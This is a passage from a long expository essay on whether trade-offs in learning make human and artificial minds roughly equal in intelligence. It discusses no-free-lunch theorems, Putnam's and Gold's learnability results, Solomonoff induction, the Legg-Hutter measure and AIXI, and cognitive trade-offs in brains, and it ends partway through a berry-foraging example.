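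A small calculation shows what is right in each position. Suppose a mind has to learn some way of sorting all seven-by-seven grids of black and white dots into two groups. There are 2⁴⁹ such grids, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Each can go into either group, so there are 2 to the power of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ways to sort them. A memory of *B* bits has only 2ᴮ possible states, so it can represent at most 2ᴮ ways of sorting. If the brain's synapses store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, a rough estimate from Bartol's measurements, then a person could never learn more than a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to sort these grids. A machine with a million times as much memory would have enough for eight-by-eight grids, but not for nine-by-nine ones.

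By this count, LeCun is right that people are extremely narrow, and any machine would be too. But nearly all of these ways of sorting are as patternless as a series of coin tosses, and nobody would want to learn them. Hassabis can fairly say that a mind is general if it can learn the patterns in the world. All finite minds look about equally poor by this count only because it gives a meaningless sorting the same weight as telling a 3 from an 8.

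Neither man was arguing that people and machines are equal, or about how good current systems were. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, both said that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis has since become more optimistic. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, although he insisted that real AGI must cover the full range of human cognition and be capable of original thought (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

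LeCun set out his view at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, written with Goldfeder and colleagues. They object that people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and left them unable to echolocate. They argue that the same pressures apply to machines. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, but the tasks can also compete for the network's capacity, so that learning one makes it worse at another, a problem called negative transfer. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, and they argue that an AI for protein folding should not also be the one that folds laundry.

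Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system that did both jobs might match the protein specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Some large AI models already work roughly like this. One mind could then have the abilities of many specialists, provided it had the resources to house them all. And if a protein specialist does beat the all-purpose machine at folding proteins, the specialist is also a machine, so the result is not evidence that the human brain can match either. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialisation to be the way to build the superhuman learners they hope for. On their account, trade-offs are a reason to expect humans to be inferior in one important domain after another.

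### A worked example

Suppose only four domains matter: mathematics, language, movement and dealing with people. A mind's score in each is the square root of the resources it uses there, so returns diminish. A score of 5 takes 25 units of resources, and a score of 10 takes 100.

A mind that spends its 100 units evenly scores 5 in every domain. It is on its frontier, so it can improve in one domain only by getting worse in another. To raise its mathematics score to 6, it needs 11 more units (36 − 25). If it takes them from movement, its movement score drops to √14, or about 3.7. Premises 5 and 6 are both true of this mind.

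They are also true of a mind with 400 units, which could spend them in many ways, including these two.

| Mind | Mathematics | Language | Movement | People | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, spent evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 400 units, spent evenly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 units, spent 324, 36, 36 and 4 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If the larger mind divides its resources evenly among tasks, it is twice as good as the smaller one at everything, even though it faces the same kind of trade-off. So premise 7 does not follow from premises 5 and 6.

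The uneven mind looks more like what defenders of rough equality have in mind. It is brilliant at mathematics and poor with people, and the smaller mind beats it in that one domain. Each mind is better at something. To find out which is better overall, let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to dealing with people, and let the other three domains divide the rest equally. The larger mind's weighted average is

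(18 + 6 + 6)(1 − w)/3 + 2w = 10 − 8w

The smaller mind's average is 5 whatever the weights are. It scores higher only if 10 − 8*w* is less than 5, so *w* must be more than 62.5%. Dealing with people would have to matter more than mathematics, language and movement combined.

That threshold depends on how the remaining weight is split among the other domains. If all of it goes to language, where the larger mind leads by one point, the smaller mind wins once dealing with people has more than 25% of the weight. If all of it goes to mathematics, the threshold rises to 81.25%.

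The result also depends on the kind of average, as it did when Fourati rescored GPT-5. With equal weights, the uneven mind has an arithmetic mean of 8 and a geometric mean of 6, both higher than the smaller mind's 5. Its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, is 4.5, so the smaller mind scores higher on that measure with a quarter of the resources. Someone defending the human brain could argue for the harmonic mean because a serious weakness can ruin everything else. This might be reasonable for a job that needs all four abilities at once, but it is a poor way to judge a mind that can leave the jobs it does badly to someone else.

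### What equality would require

For premise 7 to hold in the example, the minds would need equal budgets or another difference that made up for the unequal ones. That difference could be efficiency. If the larger mind got only half as much from the same resources, it would spend 400 units evenly and score 5 in each domain, the same as the smaller mind.

The brain does have such an advantage in how it uses data. In February 2026 Hassabis said the brain is remarkably efficient with data because it can understand things without taking in the whole internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. So a machine may need far more resources just to keep up. But it would be a coincidence if its extra resources exactly offset its lower efficiency, and the balance would not last if engineers improved either one.

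A difference in efficiency can also vary by domain, and this may be the best version of the trade-off argument. Suppose the brain scores twice as high as a machine at dealing with people on any given budget, and the machine scores twice as high at mathematics. With equal budgets, each would lead in one domain because of how it was built. But in the example, a machine with half the brain's efficiency can catch up with four times the budget, so the brain's built-in advantage lasts only until the machine's budget is large enough.

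Equal resources and equal efficiency would still not make all minds equal. A mind that divided its 100 units into 64, 16, 16 and 4 would score 8, 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 18, while a mind that divided them evenly would total 20. Every division gives the same total only if scores rise in direct proportion to resources and every domain has the same weight, which is the special case Premise 7 describes. If returns diminish, as they do in this example, a mind does better to spread its resources, but if practice makes further practice more productive, it may do better to concentrate them.

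Resources spent in one domain can also help in others. A child who learns to read also gets better at history and law, and a mind that finds what several domains have in common can improve in more than one of them with the same effort. This is another reason that minds with the same budget have different totals.

### Replies from outside biology

The blogger Kaura answered both Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (2017). Kaura agrees that no mind can optimise everything, but thinks that most trade-offs in human thinking come from human biology. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, shed heat and run on very little energy. It also evolved to win friends and find mates, which sometimes conflicts with thinking clearly. A designed mind would have none of these problems, so it could give up abilities that only an animal needs and use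 the resources for something more useful.

Kaura points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, although one might expect the opposite if more of one ability meant less of another. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it appears. In the worked example, minds with 100 and 400 units that divide them evenly would show a perfect correlation between mathematics and language because their totals differ, even though each mind can improve at one only by getting worse at the other. The correlation among people's abilities is much better evidence against premise 7, because it means that some people do better than others in most domains at once. If the totals are unequal even among human brains, it is hard to see why they should be equal between brains and machines.

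Kaura also argues that a machine could make many trade-offs temporary. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with one balance between them, but a machine might switch between a mode that favours memory and one that favours creativity. For example, if a machine can move all of its 100 units to whichever domain it is using, it will score 10 there, while a mind with 100 units permanently divided equally among the four domains scores 5 in each. The machine therefore beats the fixed mind in all four domains, as long as it works in one at a time. If it uses two at once, it scores about 7 in each, and if it uses all four, it scores 5 in each, the same as the fixed mind.

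A machine can reassign computing power in a moment, but it can't reassign time already spent on training or memory that has to hold every skill it may need later. People can also reassign their capacity to some extent, by focusing on one thing, so the machine's advantage depends on how much more of its capacity it can reassign than they can.

Kaura replies that human civilisation comes fairly close to being a superorganism. People can live almost anywhere, and they can remove every tardigrade (a tiny animal famous for surviving almost anything) from a square kilometre, while tardigrades cannot do the same to people. No individual could manage this. Civilisation does it by combining specialists, who have to communicate slowly in words. An artificial mind could combine specialised parts in the same way and pass information between them much faster. This fits the exception that Goldfeder and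 colleagues make for systems that contain specialists.

Kaura concludes that a designed mind could make people look like mice or ants by comparison, but concedes that nobody knows at what point artificial minds would face trade-offs. The essay therefore makes a good case that human limits need not apply to machines, but its case that machines' own limits are far beyond ours is weaker.

### Whether "overall" means anything without weights

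In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten responds to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Felten compares intelligence with playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because each is far better at every skill. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. This comparison doesn't depend on how the dimensions are weighted, since four scores of 10 beat four scores of 5 under any weighting.

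Felten adds that a superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims are true, because it only has to outperform people, not be unlimited or resemble a human mind. He expects machines to do so gradually, in one dimension after another. Hassabis's standard for AGI fits this view well, since a machine that matched people across the full range of human cognition and beat them at chess would be superior without having to weigh one ability against another.

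The comparison does need a list of dimensions, though. A reader of Felten's post remarks that we know the component skills of centre field much better than we know those of intelligence. A long enough list will also nearly always include something that the weaker party does better. Felten could probably beat most centre fielders at computer security, which is irrelevant only because computer security is not part of baseball. Leaving a skill off the list gives it a weight of zero. Nobody objects to leaving computer security off the list for baseball, but people disagree about which skills belong on the list for minds in general.

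For now, neither people nor machines are better at everything. In February, Hassabis described current systems as "jagged intelligences", very good at some things and very poor at others, the Hindustan Times reported. Ranking such a system against a human mind requires choosing how much weight to give each ability, and the obvious choices give very different results.

Hoel discusses a definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's performance on all possible problems and gives simpler problems more weight. He thinks Einstein and everyone else would score rather low on it, because people are very bad at most possible problems, like the one about matching pixels. Kaura would count only the skills that help a mind predict and influence the real world. Goldfeder and colleagues want to count tasks that have "utility", but they leave open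 whether this means economic value, what a society agrees on, or something else. A parent choosing someone to look after a baby would use different weights again, and a person might win easily on those weights but lose badly on Legg and Hutter's. Nobody chose these weightings to produce a tie, and there is no particular reason to expect one.

Two minds are not necessarily equal just because neither is better overall, so a defender of the trade-off argument cannot establish equality by refusing to choose weights. Suppose the mind with scores of 18, 6, 6 and 2 were equal to the mind with four 5s. Raising the first mind's mathematics score to 19 should then make it the better of the two, but without weights it does not, because that mind still scores lower at dealing with people. The defender might answer that the minds are only *roughly* equal, so one extra point is too little to matter. But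 without weights, even a mathematics score of a thousand would not make the first mind better, and two roughly equal minds would not stay roughly equal after a change that large. The defender has therefore described two minds that cannot be compared overall.

Kelly's first claim has the same problem. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions, then so is "about as smart as humans". Premise 7 would then be as meaningless as the claim it is meant to answer.

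## What theorems say about a learner without limits

Premise 7 has one exact mathematical version, in which all learners are equal. Some other results count against the superiority argument instead, and they apply to any machine that learns by running a program, however much memory it has.

### A sequence to defeat any machine

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a machine that predicts each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s after seeing the digits before it. The machine has learned the sequence if all its predictions are right from some point onwards. An ideal machine would learn every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program could print.

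Putnam proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. For any predicting program, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts after seeing the digits before it. The program gets every digit of this sequence wrong. Yet the sequence is computable, because another program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing its output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a version for predictors that state probabilities, where each new digit is one the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.

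Suppose, for example, that a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first prediction is 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it predicts 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, a pattern a child could predict. A better program could check for alternating digits, but making each digit the opposite of its prediction would produce a different sequence that defeats it too. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

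If premise 1 means unlimited range and the mind runs on a computer, this makes the premise false. Hassabis's remark about learning anything computable also needs qualifying, since no single learning program can discover every computable pattern from the data.

Putnam attacked the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive logic using patterns such as a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, so a good method need not be able to learn it. Putnam insisted that scientists could establish such a law if it were true. Carnap's reply is reasonable if the goal is a useful learner, but it gives up the goal of a learner without limits.

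Putnam also thought that his argument does not apply to science, because scientists invent theories. A scientist can keep using the first proposed theory that fits all the data so far, and will arrive at the right one if somebody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that this method has no advantage, because once one specifies which theories get proposed and in what order, Putnam's argument applies to it as to any other predictor. So if a program could reproduce a person's predictions, that person would also fail on some computable sequence.

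More encouragingly for the superiority argument, Belot also shows that for every learning program there is another that learns everything the first one does and more. The new program contains the old one and a list of extra sequences. It follows the old program until it makes a mistake, then uses the first sequence on the list that fits the data until that sequence gets something wrong, then switches back, and so on. If the old program would eventually have stopped making mistakes, the new one will too, because it eventually either stays with the list without error or returns to the old program for good.

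If a program could reproduce a person's predictions, this result means that some machine could learn every sequence the person could learn, and others as well. That is close to premise 3 and does not require unlimited capacity. But the machine has to run both parts, so it needs more resources, and it may make more mistakes before it learns a sequence. The result covers only prediction, where a mistake does no lasting harm.

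More computation can also let a learner learn more kinds of patterns. Belot reports a theorem that a program can learn a family of computable sequences only if they can all be computed within the same fixed limit on computing effort. The mathematicians Lenore and Manuel Blum described the learnable sequences as "the ones that can be computed rapidly". So a learner that does more work before each prediction may be able to learn patterns that a less thorough one never would, even though a slow computer can eventually run any program that a fast one can.

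### Learners that no computer could run

A defender of premise 1 might give up the requirement that the mind run a program. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that combines every computable hypothesis about a sequence. In Sterkenburg's notation, the probability it gives to a string of data *x* is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

where μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to the data and wᵢ is the weight that hypothesis *i* has at the start. Hypotheses that gave a high probability to what actually happened gain influence over the next prediction.

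Sterkenburg proves that this mixture does nearly as well as any hypothesis in it. He measures a predictor's loss at each step as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that appeared, so a probability of one half means a loss of one bit. Over a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log₂ wᵢ. If the best hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than if that hypothesis had been used alone from the beginning.

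The mixture would learn every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be a program. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, because some candidate programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general test identifies them. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin developed a version that includes these programs. A computer can produce estimates that approach this version's predictions, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. Sterkenburg concludes that this version does not escape Putnam's argument either.

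Approximations lose much of the ideal's appeal. Legg writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that practical methods based on similar ideas are less general and use data much less efficiently. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation matches the ideal's long-run behavior.

Some limits would remain even for a mind that could compute uncomputable functions. E. M. Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) concerns a learner that hears sentences from an unknown language and must identify it. Gold proved that if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify all of them from correct sentences alone.

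A simple example shows why. Suppose every sentence is a row of *a*'s. The first language contains only *a*, the second contains *a* and *aa*, the third adds *aaa*, and so on, while the infinite language contains every such row. A speaker repeats *a* until the learner guesses the first language, then uses *a* and *aa* until it guesses the second, and continues this way. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the speaker stays with that finite language forever and the learner never identifies it. If the learner makes all of them, the speaker eventually uses every row, and the learner never settles on the infinite language.

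Extra memory or time would not help, because the speaker never supplies the missing information. The task would be easy if a teacher also pointed out rows that were *not* sentences. The learner could guess the infinite language until it heard of a row that did not belong, then look for the longest row that belonged. Turing had a similar worry about teaching by reward and punishment alone.

Belot considers how many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s a learner can learn to predict when neither the learner nor the sequence has to be computable. After any finite string of digits, the learner's rule determines everything it would go on to predict if all its predictions came true. Each finite string therefore yields one complete guess about the infinite sequence, and the learner can learn only the sequences it would guess. One can number the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, so one can also number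 the sequences the learner learns. But no numbered list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so the learner fails on far more sequences than it learns.

Letting the learner keep making mistakes, as long as they become rarer and rarer, makes little difference. Belot uses a game to explain the comparison. Two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, and the second player can always prevent the learner from succeeding. On each turn, the second player doubles the length of the sequence with digits the learner predicts wrongly, so at least half the predictions up to that point are wrong.

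Almost all the cases in these counts, like almost all the ways to sort a grid of dots, have no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them. The counts rule out literally unlimited range, but they apply equally to brains, so a machine could still be far better than people at learning the sequences that matter.

### Memory without a bias

Suppose a doctor records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient and wants to predict whether a treatment will work. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A learner that memorises the outcome for 10,000 of them has covered slightly less than 1%. It has no basis for predicting the other 99% unless it assumes some connection between cases. For any combination it has not seen, exactly half of all the rules that fit the outcomes it has memorised predict success, and half predict failure.

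More memory lets the learner fill in more of the table, but the table soon becomes too large to complete as the number of facts grows. With 100 facts there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine that recorded a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to finish.

An inductive bias helps much more. Suppose the learner assumes that a single fact determines the outcome. That leaves only 40 rules, because each of the 20 facts could mean success or failure. If the assumption is true, and all combinations of facts are equally common, the learner can identify the right rule from 12 random patients 99% of the time, and that rule predicts the outcome correctly for all 1,048,576 combinations.

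A second learner makes the weaker assumption that no more than three facts matter. This allows up to 291,840 rules, and 130 random patients are enough to find the right one at least 99% of the time. The second learner needs about ten times as many patients as the first but can handle thousands of times as many rules. If the outcome depended on ten facts, both learners could fail, however many patients they saw. Hall described this connection between speed and range, and unlimited memory does not remove it.

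A suitable bias can also fail if the data are unrepresentative. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a learner that has to label the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. The learner prefers the simplest rule that fits. If it sees only the labels of 0000 to 0111, which are all 0, the simplest rule is that every label is 0. That rule is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If a separate coin toss decides whether it sees each label, it will very probably find the right rule.

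### When every learner is equal

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that all learners are equally accurate on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally. With *k* possible labels, every learner gets (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong on average, so with two labels it is right half the time. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a corresponding result for methods that search for the best solution to a problem, and both results are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

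A small example shows how the first theorem works. Three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A and B have the same label, one learner predicts that label for C and another predicts the opposite. If A and B have different labels, both learners guess 0.

| True labels of A, B and C | Continuing learner predicts | Reversing learner predicts | Probability in an uneven world |
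|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 0.033 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) | 0.033 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0.033 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) | 0.033 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 0.033 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) | 0.033 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 0.4 |

Every learner, including these, predicts C correctly in four of the eight cases. This is because any labels the learner sees for A and B fit exactly two cases, one where C is labeled 0 and one where it is labeled 1, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

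The result changes if some cases are more likely than others. In the last column, the two cases where all the labels match have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.2 equally. The continuing learner is now right 87% of the time (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.033 + 0.033), and the reversing learner 13%.

Uneven probabilities do not always make a difference, however, because a learner can beat chance only if the labels it has seen are evidence about the others. If the cases 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 had a probability of 0.3 each and the other six shared the rest equally, the labels of A and B would still give no evidence about C's, and every learner would again be right half the time.

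Equal weighting removes all such evidence. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even if people have seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years, a uniform assumption about possible sky colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. Few people would accept that assumption, and rejecting it is the usual reply to the theorem.

### A world with patterns

Lattimore and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to describe what is special about the actual world. A very short program can print a million 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results. They propose that a learner should give simple patterns more weight than complex ones, which is a precise form of Occam's razor.

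They prove that with this weighting some learner can beat chance. They call this theorem extremely weak, since it covers a learner that has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of cases, and the advantage could be tiny. They get stronger results for a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. Given a suitable sample, this learner does well on any problem with a simple enough solution. But no program can carry out this method exactly, because it measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

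*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) looks for this simplicity in real data. A random string can hardly ever be compressed by much. The chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter can print it is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, about one in 10³⁰. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables. Most of the labels compressed well, so they were almost certainly not random.

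Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks built for computer vision could learn from data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on web pages into the form of images. The networks still learned something that carried over to new cases, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Language models, which predict text, also favoured simple number sequences, even before any training. The researchers conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can do well across many domains.

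This is good evidence against the idea that every domain needs its own learner. But the tables are not a random sample of the world's problems, because people tend to collect data where they already expect to find a pattern. The vision networks also only had to do better than chance on those tables, not be the best learners for them. And preferring simplicity is still a bias. Belot describes any learning method as "a bet about what the world is like", and a learner that prefers simplicity will do badly in a world without it.

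### What remains of the trade-off argument

The no-free-lunch theorem proves a form of premise 7, which Hoel's informal principle could not do. It shows that every mind has the same average performance if all possible problems have equal weight. But this equality is too broad to be useful, because it also includes tossing a coin and a program that always answers 0. The trade-off argument therefore establishes little if people and artificial minds are equal only in this sense.

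The theorem implies that a mind with infinite memory would have the same average performance as a mind with almost none, so it doesn't support the idea that minds are equal because they have to divide limited resources.

A more modest trade-off still exists, since any bias that helps with some possible problems does harm with others. In the worked example, the continuing learner gains when all three labels match and loses when only the third is different. But these losses matter only if the problems that cause them come up. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, argues that an artificial general intelligence has to do well only in our universe, and that its successes here can be offset by failures in universes that do not exist.

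These losses can occur in practice when different domains reward opposite biases. Expecting things to stay the same works well for predicting the colour of the sky but badly for predicting fashion. A machine that designed its own biases, as Sotala suggested, could use a different bias for each domain once it had learned which one worked there.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that choosing among biases costs surprisingly little data. Suppose a machine trains *N* different learners and tests them all on *n* new examples. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate of whichever one it chooses exceeds the error rate in the test by at most

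√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 learners, 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2.4 percentage points. With a million learners, it rises only to 3.0 points. The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same source as the test, and it doesn't help if all the learners are bad. Training a million learners would also take a lot of computation, but a mind with enough of it could try far more biases than a person could.

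The theorem puts people and machines in the same position across possible worlds, but it gives almost no basis for judging which would do better in this one. Judging that requires a way of weighting problems that is neither uniform nor arbitrary.

### A universal score

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, whom AISafety.info quotes, points out that judging methods by their worst case is no more useful than a uniform average, because a brute-force search of every possibility already meets that standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence (2007), which Hoel discussed, uses an average weighted towards simplicity instead. It scores an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments as

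Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent's policy, which is a rule that gives its next action for any history of actions and observations.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
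- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting intelligence score.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. An agent that expects 0.9 of the maximum reward in the first environment adds about 0.0009 to its score, while a perfect result in the second adds only about 0.000001. Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, but their weights shrink fast enough to keep the sum of all the weights below 1.

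The policy with the highest score is Hutter's AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's predictor to choosing actions. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. This is about as close as anyone has come to an exact definition of the mind described in the superiority argument.

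AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody could build it even with unlimited hardware. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable policies can come as close to its score as one likes. One such policy looks up AIXI's actions in an enormous table that covers every possible history up to some point. The measure discounts later rewards, so if the table is long enough, what happens after it ends hardly affects the score. A machine with such a table would act like a learner and score almost as high as AIXI without having learned anything itself. So the measure ranks minds by what they achieve rather than by their capacity to learn, which is how the superiority argument ranks them.

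Laurent Orseau proved that there are also computable environments in which AIXI never comes to act as well as possible, even in the long run. This is because AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never find out about those it avoids. Similarly, a diner who always orders the same dish can become very good at predicting how it will taste and never discover that another dish is better.

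### The ranking depends on the machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a single command for "play chess", chess would count as very simple in that language. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language.

This choice matters less for prediction. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language alters every complexity by a limited amount. If the translator is 20 bits long, a pattern's weight can fall by a factor of about a million. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from this after a limited number of extra mistakes, whereas an agent may not be able to recover from even one.

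Leike and Hutter give the example of a simple environment in which an agent gets full reward forever if its first action is α, and nothing forever if its first action is β. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with α then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, regardless of how well they would behave in other environments.

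The reference machine can also affect what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on. Suppose AIXI's reference machine makes this environment so simple that AIXI gives it a probability of about 91%. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 0.09, so AIXI will follow the policy if doing so has an expected value above 0.1. The environment looks normal as long as AIXI follows the policy, so AIXI never gets evidence that the punishment is imaginary.

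The choice of reference machine can make AIXI imitate nearly any computable policy, including a very bad one. Its intelligence can then be almost as low as the measure allows, even when an ordinary reference machine defines the score. Changing only the machine that defines the score can also bring AIXI close to 0 and some other policy close to 1. For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives nearly the highest possible score.

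These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural. One could require a natural machine instead, but nobody has found an acceptable definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, and found that this does not lead to a stable ranking. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and some bad machines would still be allowed. For example, one such machine makes AIXI follow a policy until its expected reward falls to 0.001. Running the ordinary machine on it takes only about 10 extra bits, and if the policy is simple, the translation in the other direction need not be very long either.

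A different remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a modified agent, BayesExp, whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where the best possible reward is low, since it then only has to do as well as is possible inside the trap.

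Even a mind with unlimited memory and computation risks keeping its initial mistakes if it explores too little and doing itself permanent harm if it explores too much. More thinking does not remove this trade-off, because the missing information is in the world. But this does not show that all minds handle the trade-off equally well, which premise 7 would require.

### "Superior overall" after these results

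The Legg-Hutter measure compares minds overall without a hand-picked set of domains, but it requires a choice of reference machine, and that choice sets the weights. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, then some reference machine would put that person near the top of the ranking, and another would do the same for a chess program. We would learn little about the person or the chess program from either ranking.

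Felten avoided weights by looking for a mind that is better in every dimension. This does not work if the dimensions are all the computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that in this class no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents behave the same way up to some point and then choose different actions, some computable environment gives full reward from then on for the first agent's action and none for any other. The second agent does worse there, even if it is much better at everything people care about.

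This is consistent with Belot's result that for every predictor there is one that learns more. Belot's improved predictor can switch methods after a mistake and still succeed, but an agent may lose all its future rewards through its first mistake.

A shorter list of environments makes comparisons possible again. For example, a machine might beat a person at every task that people need done, or at every problem that scientists want to solve. That would be important, but a defender of premise 4 would still have to justify choosing that list. The justification will depend on what is useful or important to someone, which no theorem about learning can settle.

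## Whether brains pay for every gain in ability

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem equal weight, but brains evolved to handle particular problems in one world, using very little energy. If premise 7 applies to brains, anything that makes a brain better at one thing should make it worse at others by about the same amount. Researchers have looked for such tradeoffs in people taking drugs, in fish and flies bred for better minds, and in wild animals. They often find a tradeoff, but in the breeding experiments it mostly affects the body rather than other mental abilities.

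### Four properties that conflict

The most general account of mental trade-offs, *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018), describes four properties of any system with a function, whether it evolved or was built.

- Performance is how well the system produces the intended result.
- Efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it needs.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working when something disturbs or damages it.
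- Flexibility is how wide a range of inputs it can handle.

Improving one aspect of a brain's performance usually makes another worse. The best-known case is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose a shepherd sees a wolf or a dog in the distance and identifies it correctly 60% of the time with a single glance. If the glances are independent and the shepherd goes with the majority, five glances give the right answer 68% of the time and 25 give it 85% of the time, but the extra glances give a wolf more time to get closer.

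A machine would also lose accuracy by hurrying. But if it could take 25 glances in the time the shepherd takes one, it would be right 85% of the time, which would make it much better than the shepherd at spotting wolves.

Del Giudice and Crespi discuss many other conflicts of this kind. For example, a system that adapts easily to new conditions may also be easier to disrupt. They do not argue that the gains and losses add up to the same total in every mind. Griffin, Gosrani and Eccles (2026) come a little closer to the trade-off argument in *Beyond Comorbidity*, a review of autism, ADHD and depression. They reason that no mind can suit every environment, so every cognitive profile has both strengths and vulnerabilities. This is probably true, but a mind could have both and still have far more strengths than vulnerabilities.

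### Why people are not already cleverer

Some drugs improve attention or memory in at least some people. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why evolution had not already made these improvements if a small chemical change can produce them. They answered that more of a mental ability is not always better, for two reasons.

One reason is that too much of an ability can spoil the task it is meant for. They illustrate this with a formula for how long to stick with one goal before moving on, which is easiest to picture as berry picking. After *t* seconds at a (very small) bush, a forager has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and it takes five seconds to reach the next bush. The average rate of picking is

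(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

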